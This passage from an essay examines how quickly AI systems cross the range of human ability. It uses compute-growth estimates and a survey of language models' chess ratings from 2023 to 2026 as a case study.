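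Computing power now grows much faster than it did for chess programs, which took forty years to get a ten-millionfold increase. The LessWrong post puts the present growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, and Greenblatt puts it at about fifteenfold. At those rates a machine would cross six standard deviations in four to five years on Greenblatt's main estimate, and in under two on the LessWrong one. Both are much faster than chess and much slower than Yudkowsky's month. Greenblatt expects the pace to rise once AI can do AI research unaided, with perhaps six tenfold increases in the first year, which would cut his four to five years to about ten months. He also says that machines have historically taken longer to get past the top of the human range than his standard-deviation model predicts.

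No human brain computes 60 times as much as another, let alone 100,000 times. A participant in the 2023 discussion argued that energy limits hold the whole human range to a factor of ten at most, and probably about two. Brain volume varies by about 12% per standard deviation, so six standard deviations also come to a factor of about two. The large factors in the table are therefore how much more computing power AI developers would need to imitate differences that have other causes in people, perhaps better wiring or fewer harmful mutations. If AI gained as much from extra computing power as brains seem to, a tenfold increase might cover the entire range. Greenblatt expects AI to move towards the brain's rate of return, but mainly once it is well beyond human ability, which would be too late to speed up its passage through the human range.

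## Language models at the chessboard

Hitech, Deep Blue and AlphaZero were all built to play chess, so one could reply that a general machine would cross the human range differently. Language models offer a way to check. A *language model* is a neural network that learns from an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of text, and its makers want it to write, program and answer questions. The collection includes chess books and records of games, so the model picks up some chess. Its rating might show how well general ability lets a player do at chess without years of special study.

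Language models' chess ratings depend heavily on the test. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 got a rating of 758 on one test and 1686 on another. The 928-point difference is nearly half the gap between a beginner and Carlsen.

### 2023 and 2024: continuing the record of a game

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a *completion model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Testers gave it the moves of a game in ordinary chess notation and took the next move it wrote as its reply. The programmer Grant Slatton (2023) estimated its strength at about 1800. It easily beat the chess engine Stockfish at a level he put at 1700, lost respectably at the next level (2000), and never gave an illegal move. It also beat the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, a casual player.

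Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, ran hundreds of games with different prompts and engines and estimated a rating of about 1750, but he found illegal moves in 16% of the games. People rated 1750 hardly ever make illegal moves, and the rating depends on how the tester treats them. If a player forfeits 16% of its games against every opponent, it can't score more than 84%, so its results would never place it more than about 290 points above an opponent, however weak.

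Chat models, which companies train further to hold conversations, did much worse. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead, even when Slatton described the board to it. Carlini couldn't get GPT-4 through a game without it making illegal moves. The forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* was slightly more favorable, rating ChatGPT at around 1000 with the right prompt.

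A year later the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight set 13 models against Stockfish on its lowest difficulty, and gave each of them the same query, as Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well, although OpenAI itself ranked it with models of the older GPT-3 era. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* lists Dynomight's four possible explanations:

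- Large models learn chess from text, and the later training for conversation destroys the skill.
- OpenAI trained this model on more chess games.
- Some network designs suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model that sees a smaller share of chess learns less of it.

Two findings count against the first explanation. The gap between the raw model and the chat version was much smaller in other companies' models. In Dynomight's later experiments, summarised by Simon Willison (2024), the chat model GPT-4o played much better when the prompt included three examples of a game and a proper reply. With further changes, it played almost as well as the old completion model. So the chat model still had the skill, but the plain prompt hadn't brought it out.

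OpenAI researchers wrote in December 2023 that GPT-4's training data included chess games, selected so that the players were rated at least 1800. If the completion model learned from a similar selection, its rating of about 1800 is less surprising, and its skill at chess was less accidental than it seemed.

### 2025: a tournament and a ladder of engines

By 2025 the strongest systems were *reasoning models*, which write out their working at length before they answer. In August, Google's competition site Kaggle opened its Game Arena with a chess tournament for eight language models, most of them reasoning models. Jacobs reports in *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete* that the models communicated only in text, had up to 60 minutes a move, and got no engine and no list of legal moves. A model that kept trying illegal moves could lose the game.

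o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, in which Grok repeatedly lost its queen (Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT beats Grok in AI chess final, Gemini finishes third*). Kaggle also ran a larger all-play-all behind the scenes, with at least 40 games for each pair, and Chessdom (2025) reports the resulting estimates of human ratings: 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. These models earned their ratings against one another, so the human equivalents are only as good as the link between that pool and human players.

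*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) made the link through an engine. The project began with Saplin's *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, which reports that a plain prompt never led to a finished game between two models, so he replaced one of them with an opponent that moved at random. In the 2025 version, a message before each move tells the model that it is a professional player with the black pieces. The model can ask to see the board, ask for the legal moves or make a move, but it doesn't see the earlier moves. A model that keeps giving invalid replies, or goes ten turns without moving, loses.

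Even though they could ask for the legal moves, 35 models lost every game to the random mover in this way. Among the 44 that did better, the reasoning models won by checkmate in 45% of their games on average, and the others in less than 1%. Only o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30 games.

The best models then played Komodo's Dragon 1, an engine with 25 skill levels. Its makers equate the lowest level with a rating of 250 on the website Chess.com and add 125 points for each further level. On this scale, the random mover was rated −122 and o3, at its low setting, 758. The average Chess.com player is rated 611.

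But o3's results don't look like those of a person rated 758. It scored 82% against the level rated 250, 72% against the one rated 750, and 3% against the one rated 1375. Converting each score to a rating separately, with the 35 points that Kolasani and colleagues add for playing black, gives about 545, 950 and 805. A person who scored 72% at the middle level should have scored about 98% at the lowest. One likely cause is that the testers counted a game as lost when OpenAI's server took too long to answer, which can happen just as easily against a weak opponent.

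The format of the test mattered about as much as the choice of model. When the testers put the board and the legal moves in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, the small reasoning model o4-mini improved its score against the random mover from 73% to 97%. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 32% to 63% when another model combined DeepSeek-R1's suggestions with those of a weaker model and wrote the reply. A rating of 758 therefore measures both chess skill and the ability to follow an unfamiliar procedure.

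### 2026: above 2000 on one scale

Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* ranks its own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top of the chess table, well above the Gemini 2.5 generation. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, tracked another public leaderboard in April. Gemini 3.1 Pro was first among its 265 reasoning entries, rated 1869. Gemini 3 Pro was first in its separate "continuation" table, rated 1810, about the same as the 2023 completion model.

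The highest ratings come from a test in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026). Each model played four games against each of eight engines, starting from two common openings. The model was given the current position in a standard one-line code, along with the earlier positions, but no list of legal moves. It was asked for a detailed analysis and a legal best move. The engines had ratings from 1978 to 2865 on the scale of the chess site Lichess. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and GPT-5.6 Luna 1822.

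Each model played only 32 games because a game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15. By Elo's formula, a rating of 2201 corresponds to about 10 points out of 32 and 2071 to about 7½, so the top two models are fewer than three wins apart. Each rating has a margin of error of about ±175.

*ChessArena* (2026) reports much worse results. Over more than 800 games, none of the 13 models it tested beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates human players rated about 1100, and some lost to random play. The models may have been weaker, since work in a 2026 conference paper often dates from the year before, but the gap is so large that the test conditions probably matter too.

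| Test | Strongest general model | What the model saw | Illegal moves | Opponents | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slatton, 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Record of the game | None occurred | Stockfish at 1700 and 2000 | about 1800 |
| Acher, 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Various prompts | In 16% of games | Engines of various strengths | about 1750 |
| Game Arena, 2025 | o3 | Text, no list of legal moves | Forfeit if persistent | Other language models | 1686 |
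| Kolasani and colleagues, 2025 | o3, low setting | Board and legal moves on request | Loss after repeated failures | Dragon 1 at 250 to 1375 | 758 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Current and earlier positions | Prompt demands legal moves | Eight engines at 1978 to 2865 | 2201 |

### Which of these are human ratings?

None of the models earned its rating by playing rated people, and none of the ratings is on the FIDE scale used for Carlsen's 2882. According to the notes on the public leaderboard that grew out of Saplin's project, *LLM Chess*, Chess.com ratings cannot be compared with FIDE ratings at all. The best substitutes for human opponents are engines that have played thousands of people, or networks like Maia that learned to copy human play. ChessBenchLLM uses Maia networks to tie its ratings to long games on Lichess, and one of the eight engines in the October test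 was also a Maia network.

That test also allows a rough conversion to FIDE ratings. Bhaskar and colleagues give the median Lichess rating of grandmasters as 2730, of international masters as 2560 and of FIDE masters as 2470. The FIDE ratings that normally go with those titles are 2500, 2400 and 2300, so the Lichess figures are 160 to 230 points higher. If the same difference holds further down, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2201 would be about 2000 on FIDE's scale, the level of a strong club player. That is a guess, because the medians come from very fast games between people, while the model's rating comes from games against engines.

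The 2025 results for o3 are harder to place. Its rating of 758 is on the Chess.com scale and is affected by the problems with timeouts and procedure, while its rating of 1686 comes from a pool of about eight language models. Together they show only that o3 played somewhere between an average online player and a decent club player.

### Does chess strength follow general ability?

Language models didn't seem to get better at chess from 2023 to 2025, though they improved enormously at other things. The best general model played at a rating of 1750 to 1800 in 2023 and was still the best in Dynomight's tests in 2024, and o3 was rated at most 1686 in 2025. Meanwhile, OpenAI's o1 averaged 11.1 out of 15 on the AIME, an American mathematics contest where 10 usually puts a student in the top 5%, and outranked 89% of competitors on the programming site Codeforces. Kolasani and colleagues draw the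 same contrast, because o3, a later model than o1, still played like an average online player in their test.

Training on chess makes a much bigger difference. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates that a Llama-type network trained on chess games plays at about 2630. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model with almost no chess training to a chess network of nearly superhuman strength. They taught the pair to answer questions about positions and then to imitate about 8,400 analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought it to a rating of 1782. Next they had it analyse the positions after its own candidate moves, used Stockfish to remove the bad analyses, and trained it on the rest. After seven rounds of this it reached 2697, more than 600 points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

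The chess network supplied most of that strength. Without it, the first version's rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same rating Bhaskar and colleagues gave a model that lost all 32 of its games. The finished system is also worse at explaining chess than at playing it. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations from 1 to 5 for their use of ideas such as forks and pins, the system scored 2.76 and Sol scored 3.61. Sol's grade for itself may be biased, but Gemini also scored higher than the system, at 3.30.

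On the other side, reasoning models play far better than models that answer at once, and nobody has shown that their makers gave them more chess training. Elon Musk called Grok 4's early wins in the 2025 tournament a "side effect" and said that xAI had "spent almost no effort on chess", but his statement is the only evidence for this. Kolasani and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.69 between chess ratings and scores on a programming benchmark, but its p-value of 0.089 misses the usual standard for significance. Those two numbers imply only seven data points, at least five of which come from two models at different settings. A 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.95, which includes the 0.24 that psychologists find between test scores and chess skill in people.

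In the 2026 ratings, the strongest general models gained several hundred points without any announced chess programme. This looks like better evidence of a link between general ability and chess skill, but the ratings came from a different test, and the companies don't publish what they train on. More or better chess data could explain the gain just as well as general ability. At most, the results suggest that general ability helps somewhat and chess training helps far more.

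### What this does to the argument

If general models stay weak at chess unless they are trained on it, that would support Barnett's reply about practice, because a system could be very good at mathematics and still play chess at club level without the right training. It would also fit Chollet's distinction between skill and general ability, since the small model that reached 2697 is highly skilled at chess but has no great general ability. Chess ratings would then be a poor measure of general intelligence, and their wide human span would be weak evidence against Yudkowsky's drawing.

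This support is limited, though, because Bhaskar and colleagues gave their model a ready-made chess expert to consult, which no human student can have. Their result shows that skill can come from something other than general ability, but it doesn't show that two people who studied equally would play equally well.

If chess strength does rise with general ability, the practice reply would be weaker, because a general machine would climb the human ratings by becoming more able. The reply would still have some force, because a language model may have read more games than any grandmaster, and in that sense it has practised. But the speed of the climb would be a fair test of the *narrow building gap*, since the engineers would be working on general ability all along.

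How fast language models have improved at chess depends on the starting date, as it did for AlphaZero. In 2020 a version of GPT-2 trained on chess still couldn't finish a game. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reports that it lost every game against the weakest level of Stockfish by making illegal moves. Three years later gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was at about 1800, and by 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 2201. Counting from 2020, language models covered about two thirds of the distance from 800 to 2882 in at most six years, or a little under 60% if 2201 is really equivalent to 2000. Chess programs took about 26 years to get from 800 to Belle's 2203.

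The first 1,000 points took three years or less, and the next 200 to 400 took almost as long. If chess skill follows general ability, the advance from GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026 added only those few hundred points. Among people, six standard deviations of general ability correspond to about the same gain, going by the average correlation. Such a small gain would be odd if general ability were the main thing separating players rated 1800 from those rated 2200.

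The climb is much faster if measured from the release of o3 in April 2025, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the leaderboards within about a year. If o3's rating was 758, language models went from the bottom of the human range to 2201 in that year, which would be the fastest rise by any general system and would favor the narrow-range claim. If o3's rating was 1686, they gained about 500 points. Even the faster rise took much longer than Yudkowsky's month, and it left the models 680 points below the top of the human range.

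Giving the same chess training to language models of different general ability, then having them all play the same opponents, would settle the matter. That experiment is possible with machines but never was with people. Bhaskar and colleagues came close by accident when they were choosing a language model to build on. They gave three models of similar size the same chess training and asked each what would be possible on the board after a sequence of moves. Two answered correctly 96% and 97% of the time, and the third 80%. So the general model makes some difference even when the chess training is the same, but the test used questions about positions, and the three models never played each other.
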